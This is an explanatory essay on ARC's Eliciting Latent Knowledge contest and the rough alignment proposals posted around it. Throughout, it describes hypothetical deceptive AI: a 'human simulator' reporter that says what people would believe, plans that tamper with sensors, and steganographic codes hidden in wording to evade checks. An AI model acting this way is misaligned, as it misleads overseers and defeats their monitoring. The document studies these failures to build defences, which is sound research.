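# Posting rough alignment proposals for others to break: the ELK contest and after

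## What did the ELK contest ask for, and why could a flawed proposal win?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its human trainers cannot check. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a year-old group of two people, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, posed the problem under this name in December 2021 and ran a prize contest on it in January and February 2022. ARC was willing to pay for proposals it already knew how to break. Around the same time, researchers posted their own unfinished ideas on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites, so that readers could find flaws in them or build on them.

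### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained the problem with a toy example in which an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. The AI can combine the vault's many sensors and actuators in ways too complicated for a person to follow, and people watch the room through a camera. The core of the system is a model called the predictor, which takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted footage people would rate as good.

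Footage can look good after the diamond has gone. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the problem to a general audience with the crudest version, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The thief doesn't have to outwit the AI, because if plans are selected for good-looking footage, one that fakes the picture can score as well as one that keeps the diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan could defeat those too, and ARC thought it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

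The predictor, however, must in some sense contain the missing fact. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because a photograph covers the lens, its internal computation must represent the photograph somewhere. ARC proposed adding a second output to the model, called the reporter, that answers human questions using the predictor's internal state.

Training the reporter is hard because people can only reward answers they can check. The obvious plan is to train on easy cases, such as those where a weak AI operates the controls and any tampering is blatant, and hope that the reporter's answers stay honest in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters this training could produce: a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's own information, and a human simulator, which gives the answer a human would believe after seeing the same footage.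 Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and covered the lens with a photograph | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows. The two reporters answer those cases identically, so they have the same loss (the error score that training reduces), and nothing in the data favors the honest one. If a labeler mistakenly marks even one stolen diamond as safe, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

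To make this precise, ARC supposed that both the predictor and the humans make inferences using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator computes the human variable from the predictor's variables by looping over the coordinates until it finds the diamond. The human simulator carries over only the footage and the actions, and infers everything else as a person would. ARC did not expect real networks to be this tidy. It defended the simplification by arguing that such a predictor is possible, and that it would be strange for a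 method that works on messy real models to fail here.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC's research method is a game with two roles, a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker looks for a counterexample, a possible scenario where that strategy yields a dishonest reporter. The breaker must describe the scenario in enough detail to show which bad reporter would do as well in training as the one the builder hoped for. The builder may then argue that the scenario is implausible or contradicts itself. If that argument succeeds, the breaker needs another scenario, and if it fails, the builder needs another strategy.

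In one round from the 2021 report, the builder suggests that a trusted human operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong, and training selects against it, so the earlier counterexample no longer works. The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses the human's picture of the world but reasons better within it, as if it had checked all hundred vulnerabilities. That reporter matches the operator's labels but fails later, when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

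The breaker did not have to show that any of this was likely, but the failure had to be unmistakable, meaning that the model understood the question, gave a plainly false answer, and had the information to know it was false. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which answered the first outside suggestions, even described an army of tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with convincing fakes. The post claimed only that such failures were possible and left the builder to prove otherwise. A strategy could also use only a little more computation than training the same AI without any safeguard, which ruled out educating people until they understood everything the predictor understood.

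ARC had two reasons for holding ideas to such a strict standard. It feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. The standard also speeds up research, because one conceivable failure is enough to reject an idea without waiting for an experiment. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, valued the second reason more than most people did, because alignment theory has few natural checks on whether an insight matters and a researcher can spend years on what he called "fake progress". The drawback is that the standard rejects strategies that might work. ARC acknowledged that the hopes behind the early suggestions "may hold in practice", and it expected even some of the simplest approaches to play a part in a practical attempt at alignment.

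### What an entry had to do

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning entry to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one to defeat it. The entry did not have to solve ELK. ARC had no strategy of its own that survived the game, and a contest that demanded a full solution might well have paid nobody.

The existing counterexamples came down to nine features of a hypothetical world. All of them start from an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor and humans represent the world with different concepts. Several concern computation. Honest translation may take arbitrarily much computation while simulating a person takes little, and a reporter may be able to compute what a human will believe before it has computed what is true. Others concern tampering, which may leave nothing suspicious on camera, may be impossible to expose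 by any later action, and may not resemble the tampering humans can detect in any way they could recognize. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or argue that some of them could not occur or could not occur together.

A winning proposal could have a flaw, provided the flaw was new. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, a flaw counted as new if breaking the proposal required a further pessimistic assumption about the world. Proposals that failed without one received an honorable mention at best. As Alexander described ARC's larger aim, a mathematical proof of safety may be out of reach, but researchers can raise the number of pessimistic assumptions that must hold before a strategy fails. By that measure, a broken proposal is progress if it took more assumptions to break than earlier proposals did. ARC admitted that it made fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different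 standards in the two halves of the contest.

ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that met its minimum standard. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or could only be broken with a new idea. Prizes in between were for promising ideas ARC had already thought of, new counterexamples, and work that clarified some other part of the problem.

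ARC paid for ideas it had already had because it wanted to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute, and reinventing one of ARC's ideas in a few weeks is good evidence that someone can. Karnofsky wrote more bluntly that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. He was in a position to know because he sat on ARC's board. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) explains that this made him ineligible for a prize.

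The contest got harder as it went on because new entries had to answer a growing list of counterexamples. If several entries shared an idea, ARC could describe it in a comment under the contest post, credit the entrants and give a counterexample, which every later entry then had to answer. ARC had done something similar at the start, when it gave retroactive prizes for proposals that predated the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It added the counterexamples to those proposals to the list. Later entrants could also learn from more examples of how proposals failed.

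Dalrymple's prize-winning idea also owed much to earlier public discussion. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple estimated that the chance of coming up with it would have been about half as high without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and so had suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money. The quarter comes from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit among contributors. Half of the credit depended on both people, so the rule splits that half equally between them.

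### How rough an entry could be

ARC accepted a very broad or vague idea if it came with a new counterexample showing why that whole category of solutions could not work. Otherwise, the entrant had to describe the strategy precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it, "without wondering if that's really what you meant". ARC also accepted a broad or informal idea if the entrant included a single, very specific instance of it.

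Take the thought that telling the truth is simpler than imitating a person, so that training should penalize complicated reporters. On its own this is a hunch. Add a definite way of measuring complexity and the breaker has something to attack. Or add the observation that translating a vast enough predictor could take more machinery than simulating a human, and the hunch becomes a lesson about every strategy of its kind. (The 2021 report already contained this particular exchange, so neither version would have earned anything by itself.)

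The rule makes sense because a breaker cannot refute a proposal if its author can always reply that they meant some other version. Among themselves, ARC's researchers work informally, starting with a one-line idea and adding detail only when the breaker cannot defeat every version of it at once. Christiano and colleagues compared this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal but expects to be able to formalize it if needed. Working this way is acceptable only for someone who can supply the details when asked.

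ARC's further advice narrowed the field again. ARC suspected that better training data alone could not solve ELK, and was most interested in strategies that made the loss depend on the model's internal structure. It would hold clever ways of penalizing behavior to a higher bar. Anyone proposing a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that steers training toward one kind of solution, was supposed to have at least one concrete case with all the listed features and to confirm that the regularizer preferred the direct translator there. Entrants therefore had a fair amount of work to do before submitting, even on a proposal they might expect to fail.

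ARC was much more relaxed about what people did before they entered. They could email a rough outline and, if ARC had time, get a short verdict, ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify." Under the heading "Ask dumb questions!" ARC invited clarifying questions in the comments and promised to do its best to answer them all. Karnofsky warned that most people who tried the game would spend more than half their time working out the rules. While the report was in draft, he had asked the authors naive questions himself, including why some very basic fixes would not work. They had assumed that readers would see the problem unaided, and they changed the text after he asked.

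Entrants submitted their proposals to ARC and did not have to post them publicly. Each entrant copied a Google Doc template, filled it in and shared it with comment access so that ARC could ask questions. Submitting gave ARC permission to publish the idea with attribution. Entrants could publish their proposals themselves after the contest, or earlier if ARC had posted a counterexample to them.

ARC released the report on 14 December 2021, the first set of counterexamples on 31 December and the contest rules on 3 January 2022. It judged entries received before 14 January in a first round and closed the contest on 15 February. By the time it announced the results in March, it had received 197 proposals. ARC summarized the main types of ideas and their counterexamples, but chose not to publish every submission and encouraged entrants to post their own.

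## What did a rough ELK post contain, and how did its author mark it as rough?

On 15 February 2022, the day the contest closed, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published two posts about ELK. One applied his unfinished theory of "natural abstractions" to the vault example. The other, *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (2022), offered shortcuts that approximate the theory. Wentworth doesn't mention the contest in either post, but he credits the researchers Adam Shimi, Alex Flint and Rob Miles with discussions and counterexamples, so the ideas had already had some testing in private.

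Wentworth started by narrowing the problem. ARC wanted a reporter that could answer questions in ordinary language, but he set the language requirement aside because he thought it "harder than everything else about the problem combined" and not central. He asked only whether the predictor forecasts that a screen showing a diamond will end up in front of the camera, and he expected the answer to carry over to other kinds of sensor tampering.

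### Sensors that don't count toward the score

His first idea uses holdout data, which here means readings from sensors that play no part in choosing the plan. The predictor learns to forecast every sensor. The planner, the part of the system that searches for good sequences of actions, gets a score based on only some of them. In symbols, it picks the plan A that maximizes

E[ u(later scored readings) | do(A), earlier scored readings ]

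Here u measures how good the readings look, do(A) means that the vault carries out plan A, and E is the average under the predictor's own model. The formula does not include the holdout readings. After the planner chooses a plan, people can compare the predictor's forecasts for the scored and holdout sensors. If it forecasts a diamond on the scored cameras but an empty pedestal on a holdout camera, the plan involves tampering.

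ARC had already rejected proposals that relied on extra sensors, since a clever enough plan could fool those too. Wentworth answered that the planner has no reason to fool sensors that don't affect its score. Suppose plan A1 fakes only the scored sensors and plan A2 also fakes the holdout sensors. Both get the same score, but if faking the holdout sensors uses up anything that would help fake the scored ones more reliably, the planner prefers A1, which people can catch. Otherwise, the planner is indifferent and might still choose A2.

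Two commenters attacked this point. The first described two identical cameras on the ceiling, one scored and one held out. A screen placed some distance below them fools both, although the planner only needed to fool one. The second added that the problem gets worse with more scored cameras. If there is a whole grid of them and only a few are held out, the easiest trick is probably to fool them all at once, for example with a counterfeit diamond. This commenter thought the method would work best if people held out an entire type of data that takes separate work to fake. I think this is the most damaging objection in the thread, because it doesn't require a planner that intends to deceive. It also has the form of an ARC counterexample.

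Another commenter asked what anyone would do with the holdout readings. If the readings reveal tampering, people can shut the project down. But if people adjust the design and try again until the alarm stops, they are selecting for systems that don't set it off, and some of those will be fooling the holdout sensors as well. The commenter concluded that Wentworth had a way of finding out that ELK remained unsolved, but that it worked only once. Wentworth replied, "That is exactly correct, yes."

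A third person thought "once" was too strict. Repeated failures suggest that tampering comes easily to this kind of system, which makes a later pass more suspicious, but the evidence weakens gradually, and people could keep a second tier of holdout sensors in reserve for when the first had lost its value. The earlier commenter accepted the logic but worried that a safety team planning to rely on it might retry too many times and arrive by accident at a design that evades the check. The commenter thought it would be better to have a strong argument for safety beforehand, treat the alarm as a last line of defense, and rethink the design if it went off. By this point the commenters were treating the proposal as a backup alarm rather than a possible ELK method, and its author agreed.

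### What the thief knows

The incentive argument applies to tampering by the planner. A thief, unlike the planner, may want to fool the people watching, and so has a reason to cover every sensor. Wentworth went through the cases according to what the thief knows.

Suppose the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief hasn't noticed. The image on the thief's screen will probably lack it, and people can detect the change by comparing later readings with earlier ones. Wentworth regarded this as a version of the holdout idea, with the earlier readings as the held-out data. The comparison fails if the screen was already up at the first reading, because people then have no record of the real diamond. Wentworth considered this case impossible to handle even in principle.

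A thief who can run the AI system can ask the reporter whether a theft will occur and then do the opposite of what it predicts, which makes the answer wrong either way. Wentworth therefore assumed that thieves have no access to the system. He added that he would endorse this assumption only for ELK, not for the full alignment problem, which he took to be broader.

That leaves a thief who knows the diamond perfectly but cannot run the AI, such as one who sends live footage of the real diamond to the screen. "I do not have a solution," Wentworth wrote of this case, though he expected one to exist in principle. The forecast readings may be identical whether or not the plan leads to a theft. The planned actions still carry information about what will happen, but the predictor may never use it to compute the diamond's location, because it can forecast the footage without doing so.

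If so, there is no hidden belief to extract. Shimi's *Is ELK enough?* (2022), which appeared two minutes later and reported joint work by the same four people, explored this possibility through cases where the plan contains everything needed to locate the diamond. In these cases, a reasonable kind of predictor would lead even a direct translator to answer "Yes" regardless of where the diamond is. This challenges ELK itself as well as the hacky ideas. ARC counted a failure as unmistakable only if the model had the information to know its answer was false, and it is debatable whether a model has information that it could work out but never does.

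One commenter doubted that the hard case was so hard. The commenter argued that the readings after the tampering may be identical, but something in the earlier readings must have made the predictor forecast a thief, and people just don't know which signs to look for. This argument works if the early footage contains a clue, but not if the two futures differ only in the actions, which is the situation Wentworth had in mind.

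The last comment proposed giving the camera a deliberate defect, such as a scratch or a watermark, a rough idea that its author called "silly". This moves the tiny flaw from the diamond to the camera, so a thief who knew everything about the diamond would still miss it. It might catch a thief who replaced the video signal, but it would miss the case Wentworth started from, a screen held in front of the camera, because a scratch on the lens would show up just as well over the screen.

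### The theory behind the hacks

The companion post explains where the tiny flaw came from. Wentworth hypothesizes that the objects people recognize, such as a diamond or a wall, correspond to summaries of information that matters in many places at once. If the predictor's world model contains the same summaries, people could look for them there and find something they understand.

The mathematical version starts from a large number of random variables, X1 to Xn, which could be the frames of the vault video. The aim is to find a summary F(X) that contains less information than the full set, such that most of the variables are approximately independent of one another once F is known. The diamond's appearance belongs in F because it helps to predict hundreds of frames, while a flicker that appears only in frames 192 and 193 does not belong. The diamond's position at each moment is another such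 summary, and so is the simple physical rule for predicting its next position from the last two.

Suppose a plan might involve putting a screen in front of the camera halfway through, and the predictor gives a 10 percent chance that the stone has a nick on its left side. If the same stone stays in view throughout, learning that the early frames show the nick should raise the probability of a nick in the later frames to nearly 100 percent. If it doesn't change the forecast for the later frames, something other than the original stone is producing the later picture, possibly a screen. (Turning the stone around could also hide a single nick, so a usable check would have to look at many details.) The test needs no labels from people and no question in ordinary language, but it does need the fake to be imperfect, because a screen that reproduces every flaw preserves the connection between early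 and later frames.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) similarly asks whether the diamond appears to stay in the vault for the usual reason. In its example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, so the picture stays the same but for a different reason. The similarity is not evidence that ARC took the idea from Wentworth.

The theory could also, at least in outline, handle a predictor that never computes what happens behind the screen. If its summaries include how objects move, people might run that part of the model themselves to calculate where the diamond goes.

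Wentworth could not yet do any of this with a trained model. Apart from the computing power required, the biggest obstacle he named was that his method yields one summary that mixes everything together, including the wall, the lighting, and the diamond's shape and position at every moment. Anyone who wants to ask about the diamond first has to separate it from the rest. Counting the possible values of F might reveal that a second, on-screen diamond had been added, but any other change in the scene could also change the count.

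He hoped to get the separation from resampling, which repeatedly redraws variables given the others and checks what information survives. Redrawing the diamond's pixels more often than the rest should wear away information about the diamond faster, and the difference in speed would show which part of the summary was about the diamond. He wrote that he had not worked out the math and hoped to do so over the next few months.

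"Hacky" meant that the flaw test was a quick substitute for a calculation nobody could do yet, so a reader could break the test without refuting the theory. The word may also have made the post easier to approach, since the hacky post drew nine comments and the theoretical one drew none.

### Stubs, thought dumps and submissions

Karnofsky sent ARC two hand-wavy proposals, which he called "stubs", and ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered them. He then posted both in a comment thread so that ARC could explain why they didn't qualify. Neither was as precise as ARC asked entries to be, and he wasn't asking anyone to adopt them.

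The first stub would reward the predictor for using concepts that people can recognize. In his cartoon version, the AI scores higher if researchers examining its "digital brain" have an easier time and find more interesting things. The report's authors replied that the best predictor might think in alien concepts, so forcing it to use human ones could make it worse and let a less careful competitor get ahead.

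A follow-up question was whether this objection would also rule out every other approach, since they all push the AI away from something fast and simple. The answer was that a proposal may increase the compute needed to train the reporter but mostly may not change how the predictor is trained, a distinction that is easy to miss in the report. If training the reporter takes 10 percent as much compute as training the predictor, doubling that brings it to only 20 percent, whereas a restriction on the predictor can damage the whole system. The objection in another reply was that the proposal was too vague. A model rewarded for looking interesting will develop neurons designed to look interesting, and if the plan is for researchers to think of something clever, the counterexample is that they fail to think of anything.

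Karnofsky's second stub had the AI build a model too small to be as intelligent as the human supervisor, and scored the AI partly on how well that model did. He hoped that a human simulator would be hard to shrink, because a tiny model would be bad at imitating a larger mind. He admitted that he hadn't developed the idea far and that imitation might be easy even at that size. Still, the first stub alone got him the clearer statement of the rules he had asked for.

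Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, opened posts he published in late March with a warning that he was experimenting with a "lower quality threshold for just posting things" and was still confused about his conclusions. Readers were to treat each post as a snapshot of his thinking. In one, he considered how ELK might be solvable in practice even if it is impossible in general. One hope was that AI concepts stay close to human ones, as Wentworth's theory suggests. Gao had become less optimistic about that, because a sufficiently powerful predictor might do best by simulating every air molecule, and any period when its concepts were familiar might end before models became dangerous. His other hope was that scaling up human science takes few resources, but then ELK would only save effort and would not make anything new possible. He said his view of current methods for scaling it up rested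 on little thought and could easily change.

Abram Demski titled his post of 28 February "ELK Thought Dump", so readers could expect a collection of thoughts to sort through. In March ARC announced a prize for one of his proposals, and another researcher later wrote a long post to make the ideas easier to follow. *The ELK Framing I've Used* (2022) required less work from readers, who could use the framing if it helped and otherwise ignore it. It opens with "Epistemic Status: Uncertain", a heading LessWrong authors often use to say how far they trust what they've written, and its author says it contributes nothing new.

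Posts written for the contest looked different. *ELK contest submission* (2022), published in March after the results, describes a specific training setup in which one part of the model must get its information by asking the reporter questions. A section headed "Counterexamples" then describes how this could fail. The reporter might pass information in a code people can't read, or it might become a human simulator while the other part asks it only trivial questions, such as what the input was. The post suggests penalizing long answers to limit this. A reader who wants to break the proposal therefore knows how the training works and which objections have already been raised.

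ARC took submissions as documents sent to it directly, so sharing the ELK tag on LessWrong did not make these posts contest entries. The tag's page also lists posts from years after the contest. *A rough idea for solving ELK*, from September 2022, proposes training Gato, an AI that could play games and hold a conversation, to say honestly what it is about to do. In February 2025, a user called Q Home posted *Half-baked idea: a straightforward method for learning environmental goals?* Environmental goals are about the world itself rather than what an AI's sensors show, much like the problem of the diamond and the camera. Less than two weeks earlier, Q Home had asked the forum for popular reading on such goals and for people who wanted to discuss them.

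## What happened when others broke or extended the proposals?

ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 top prize. In its results post, ARC grouped most entries into families and described how each family fails. The largest family of winners grew out of a simpler idea that had earned only honorable mentions.

### From a random seed to the dark side of the moon

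If a thief hides the theft by hacking the camera, a direct translator's answers change but a human simulator's stay the same. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters for answers that vary more, for example answers that are hard to predict or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

A reporter's answers can vary with the predictor's state without being honest. A person watching the footage would consider several stories possible, for example that a guard is standing outside the door or that no one is there. The reporter can pick one of these stories by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a program generates random choices. Its answers then still describe only what a person might believe. If simulating a person is much easier than honest translation, so is this strategy. ARC had already listed the counterexample, so the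 best entries of this kind got an honorable mention.

The next idea was to reward answers for being useful. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, and the reporter scores well if the second AI does. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. Other entrants had it forecast later footage, or attack or defend the sensors. The random seed helps much less here if the second AI has limited computing power, because even if the answers contain information about the predictor's state, extracting it could take far too much computation.

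However, the reporter can also choose its wording. Suppose it can answer either "The diamond is on the pedestal" or "The pedestal has the diamond on it." The two sentences mean the same thing, but if the second AI learns to read them as 0 and 1, each answer carries one bit about the predictor's state. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 states. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text like this is called steganography. The reporter can also send information by using a private code to answer yes-or-no questions that people can't settle. ARC thought these channels are essentially always available, so using them as a counterexample required no new pessimistic assumption about the world. Entries that failed this way also got only an honorable mention.

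The stronger entries closed both channels. Some removed any information in the wording, or allowed only questions with a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. To send a message, the reporter then has to describe a whole believable world and encode the message in its choice of world. ARC gave the example of events on the dark side of the moon. These don't affect the vault, so the reporter can describe them however the code requires without contradicting its other answers.

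People could fix that example by not asking about the moon, but ARC had a more serious version. If a person thinks someone may have tampered with the cameras, they can no longer conclude much about the room from the footage. Then even the answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?", the question people most need answered honestly, can carry part of the code. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do all this with a feasible amount of computation. Because the counterexample depended on this substantive further assumption, ARC awarded these entries prizes. They had the same basic idea as the loosely worded entries, but won at least five times as much because they were harder to break.

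### Two winners publish their entries

*ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, belongs to this family. Its predictor has to question the reporter to get the information it needs. The authors reasoned that a human simulator discards whatever the system knows beyond human understanding, so an honest reporter should lead to better forecasts if some of the training footage can't be forecast well without that knowledge.

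A commenter had the impression that steganography in such settings has no simple solution, and asked how the post's penalties would prevent coded answers. One of the authors replied that penalizing entropy, roughly the unpredictability of the answers, would discourage needless variation in wording. This assumes that coded answers are less predictable than true ones. The author agreed that such a penalty does not address steganography in general and pointed to ARC's harder counterexample. The exchange clarified how much the proposal could handle but did not produce a stronger version.

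Hoagy Cunningham's post expanded another winning entry. In this design, the AI must sometimes turn its internal state into notes while it simulates the future, and then rebuild the state from them. In between, a model called the "Synonymizer" rewords the notes without changing their meaning, which should destroy any code in the wording. Cunningham accepted that hidden information was still the proposal's biggest flaw, and followed ARC's format of alternating counterexamples and responses.

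Cunningham responded to the moon problem by proposing to train several AIs separately and have each one read the others' notes. They would all have learned the ordinary meanings of the words, but each would probably have its own private code that the others could not read. I think this is a real addition to the chain because it targets the shared code that steganography depends on. But training AIs to use one another's notes also trains them to agree on a code. Cunningham conceded that they would eventually do so and hoped to limit how much they could hide in the meantime.

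Some plans might also be impossible to express in human language. For these, Cunningham suggested adding a few non-linguistic signals to the notes. The AI would use them for the most important things it couldn't put into words, and researchers could concentrate on working out what those few signals meant. Under the post's next heading, "Counterexample: ?", Cunningham offered two guesses. The system might be too complicated to compete with ordinary AI, or translating everything into language might make the AI so much less capable that researchers would learn little from its behavior about what it does without the notes.

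### Demski's idea and Hudson's explanation

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that was alone in its category. It uses the reporter to make a change inside the predictor and then checks whether the consequences make sense. As ARC describes it, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Take an ordinary scene and choose a different answer to one question, such as "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?"
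2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
3. Rerun everything in the predictor's computation that depends on the change.
4. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and have a person judge whether the answers are plausible.

Rubi Hudson explained the idea in a post written for SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. Hudson needed many readings to see why a human simulator with a deep understanding of the predictor couldn't pass the test. It fails because people set up the scenario, so they know the diamond is gone even if the predicted footage still shows it. The reporter has been reset and has no information that they know this. If it simulates an ordinary viewer, it will say the diamond is safe, and people can penalize it. ARC's earlier proposal with a trusted human operator used a similar advantage, but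 only in situations a person could stage.

ARC broke Demski's proposal with another hidden message. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter always checks one part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If something has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration into a description of the scenario and simulates a human who knows about that scenario. Writing a short code in one place is a much smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's whole picture of the room, so the search for the smallest change finds the code, and the reporter's later answers all look right.

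Hudson tried several repairs. Adding random noise might erase the message, but the reporter could write it in many places, and the noise might disturb an honest reporter more than a dishonest one. Penalizing changes in many places would discourage such copies, unless honest changes also have to be made in many places. Separate reporters could check one another's changes, but only until they learned one another's codes. The most promising repair borrowed from another prizewinning family of proposals, in which a compressor reduces the predictor's state to what is needed to answer questions. The compressor might also remove the message, although training could still favor messages that survive compression. Hudson considered this an improvement, but none of the repairs ruled out hidden messages.

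In the comments, a reader found a more basic gap. The reader asked whether the reporter needed a second output for proposing changes to the predictor, and sketched a possible training process. Hudson thought one step of it already required a direct translator. The reader disagreed, then noticed that the proposed changes could contain hidden messages, and asked again what the training process was meant to be. Hudson admitted misunderstanding the first question and was "not entirely certain how to efficiently generate proposals", though some kind of search seemed feasible. Hudson also said the method could serve as a final audit, after which people would scrap any system that failed and start over.

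Hudson's rewrite did not fix the proposal, but it was clear enough for a reader to find the missing step. Hudson had claimed only 60 percent confidence in representing Demski's thinking accurately, so the gap may be in the rewrite rather than in Demski's original.

### Maxwell answers ARC

John Maxwell, who received one of the retroactive prizes, had proposed training an AI to predict what a sensor would show anywhere in the vault. People would place real sensors at random and give the AI their positions, angles, and readings. In a more ambitious version, people would describe the sensor in ordinary language, so they could ask about sensors nobody knows how to build, such as one that detects microscopic robots.

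ARC objected that every sensor in the training data would be real, so a well-informed predictor might conclude that something odd had happened to the dataset when given a description of one that doesn't exist, and make a strange prediction. Even a sensible prediction might not help, because if the AI tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have tampered with the hypothetical one too, and the correct prediction would be the tampered reading.

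Maxwell replied that people control the training data and can make examples that show what an absent sensor would have recorded. They could film the vault before installing a microphone, then install it and film the same scene again. The AI would have to predict the microphone's recording from the first film, so it would do badly if it assumed that a missing microphone records nothing. For an imaginary X-ray camera, people could show the nine of hearts to an ordinary camera, place the card face down on top of a deck, and write the X-ray reading by hand, listing the nine of hearts as the top card.

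ARC answered that the AI might learn to predict the process people had used to produce the readings. This makes no difference with the playing card, because people know which card it is. But if nobody can detect a theft, the AI might report what those people would have written, which is the human simulator problem again. ARC did regard another of Maxwell's suggestions, removing the AI's knowledge of certain real sensors, as a substantive change. But it doubted this would work for an intelligent model, since it is hard to know much about human civilization without knowing that microphones are possible.

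Maxwell later won a prize for a proposal in the family that makes the reporter useful to a second AI, though there is no sign that this argument led to that entry. Another early prizewinner also replied to ARC about hypothetical sensors, arguing that some tiny sensor should detect even an army of tiny machines before the machines take over the room. The prizewinner asked for a specific counterexample and planned to use the replies to decide whether to write a formal entry.

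### Did any of this change ARC's research?

After the contest, ARC still hoped to solve ELK in the worst case. In a comment under the results, one of its researchers put the chance at perhaps one in three and wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick. In November 2022, ARC described its new approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which treats a case as suspicious if the predictor forecasts a diamond for an unusual reason. This approach does not require training a reporter to answer in ordinary language.

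Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simple example in the game of life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. If two sensors on the grid tend to respond one after the other, the reason may be a glider moving between them. A system that searches for the reason behind this correlation could therefore find the glider without first being told what a glider is.

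To do this in a neural network, ARC needs a precise definition of an explanation. Mark Xu discussed this on Daniel Filan's podcast (2023), including ARC's attempt to formalize heuristic arguments. These are mathematical arguments that give a reasonable estimate without proving it, for example by presuming that two quantities are independent until someone finds a connection.

There is no clear record of a rough post causing this change. ARC wrote that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, so some influence is possible. But ARC had already considered most of the approaches in some form, and a LessWrong moderator who featured a later ARC post did not know of any contest proposal that had seemed especially promising.

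The documented influence is between participants. Hudson worked on Demski's proposal, and Dalrymple credited his own prizewinning idea to a comment by Scott Viteri. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Viteri also won a prize for a full proposal. One contestant later wrote that most of the contest's value had come from seeing ARC's method in action. The contestant had also invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK. The friend went on to do alignment research at Anthropic, though the contestant couldn't say whether that would have happened anyway.

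David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher for a little more than a year and came away skeptical of its new direction, as he explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC wanted to use explanations of a model's behavior to detect anomalies and to estimate the probability of very rare behavior. But an algorithm that searches for such explanations has to divide limited computing power among the parts of the model's behavior. Matolcsi called this problem capacity allocation. He thought solving it was crucial for explaining anything interesting, but that it was extremely hard and had no known solution.

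An ARC researcher replied that the posts described the overall plan and the common objections to it well. In this researcher's personal view, the best case for the work was a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Such a framework would probably be useful for something even if the larger plan failed.

ARC has since adopted a goal that is easier to test. The usual way to estimate how often a network produces a certain output is to run it on many random inputs and count. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes ARC's target as methods that predict such properties by reasoning about the network and are guaranteed to be at least as accurate as sampling. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* welcomes this as a clear goal for a field whose earlier aims included "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks". The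 new goal is also very different from the contest's question of whether a reporter would tell people about the diamond.

### Later work on the same problem

Some recent experiments are closer to that question, though they are linked to the contest by resemblance, not by credit to a particular entry. *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a 2025 project, tries to get truthful answers from a language model by training it without any outside labels. When a reader asked whether it was "an ELK thing", the reply was that it was "at least related". The project addresses an average-case version of the problem, whereas ARC wanted a method that survives the worst case. The reply added that the important test would be a situation where the AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else, a test that a human simulator would fail.

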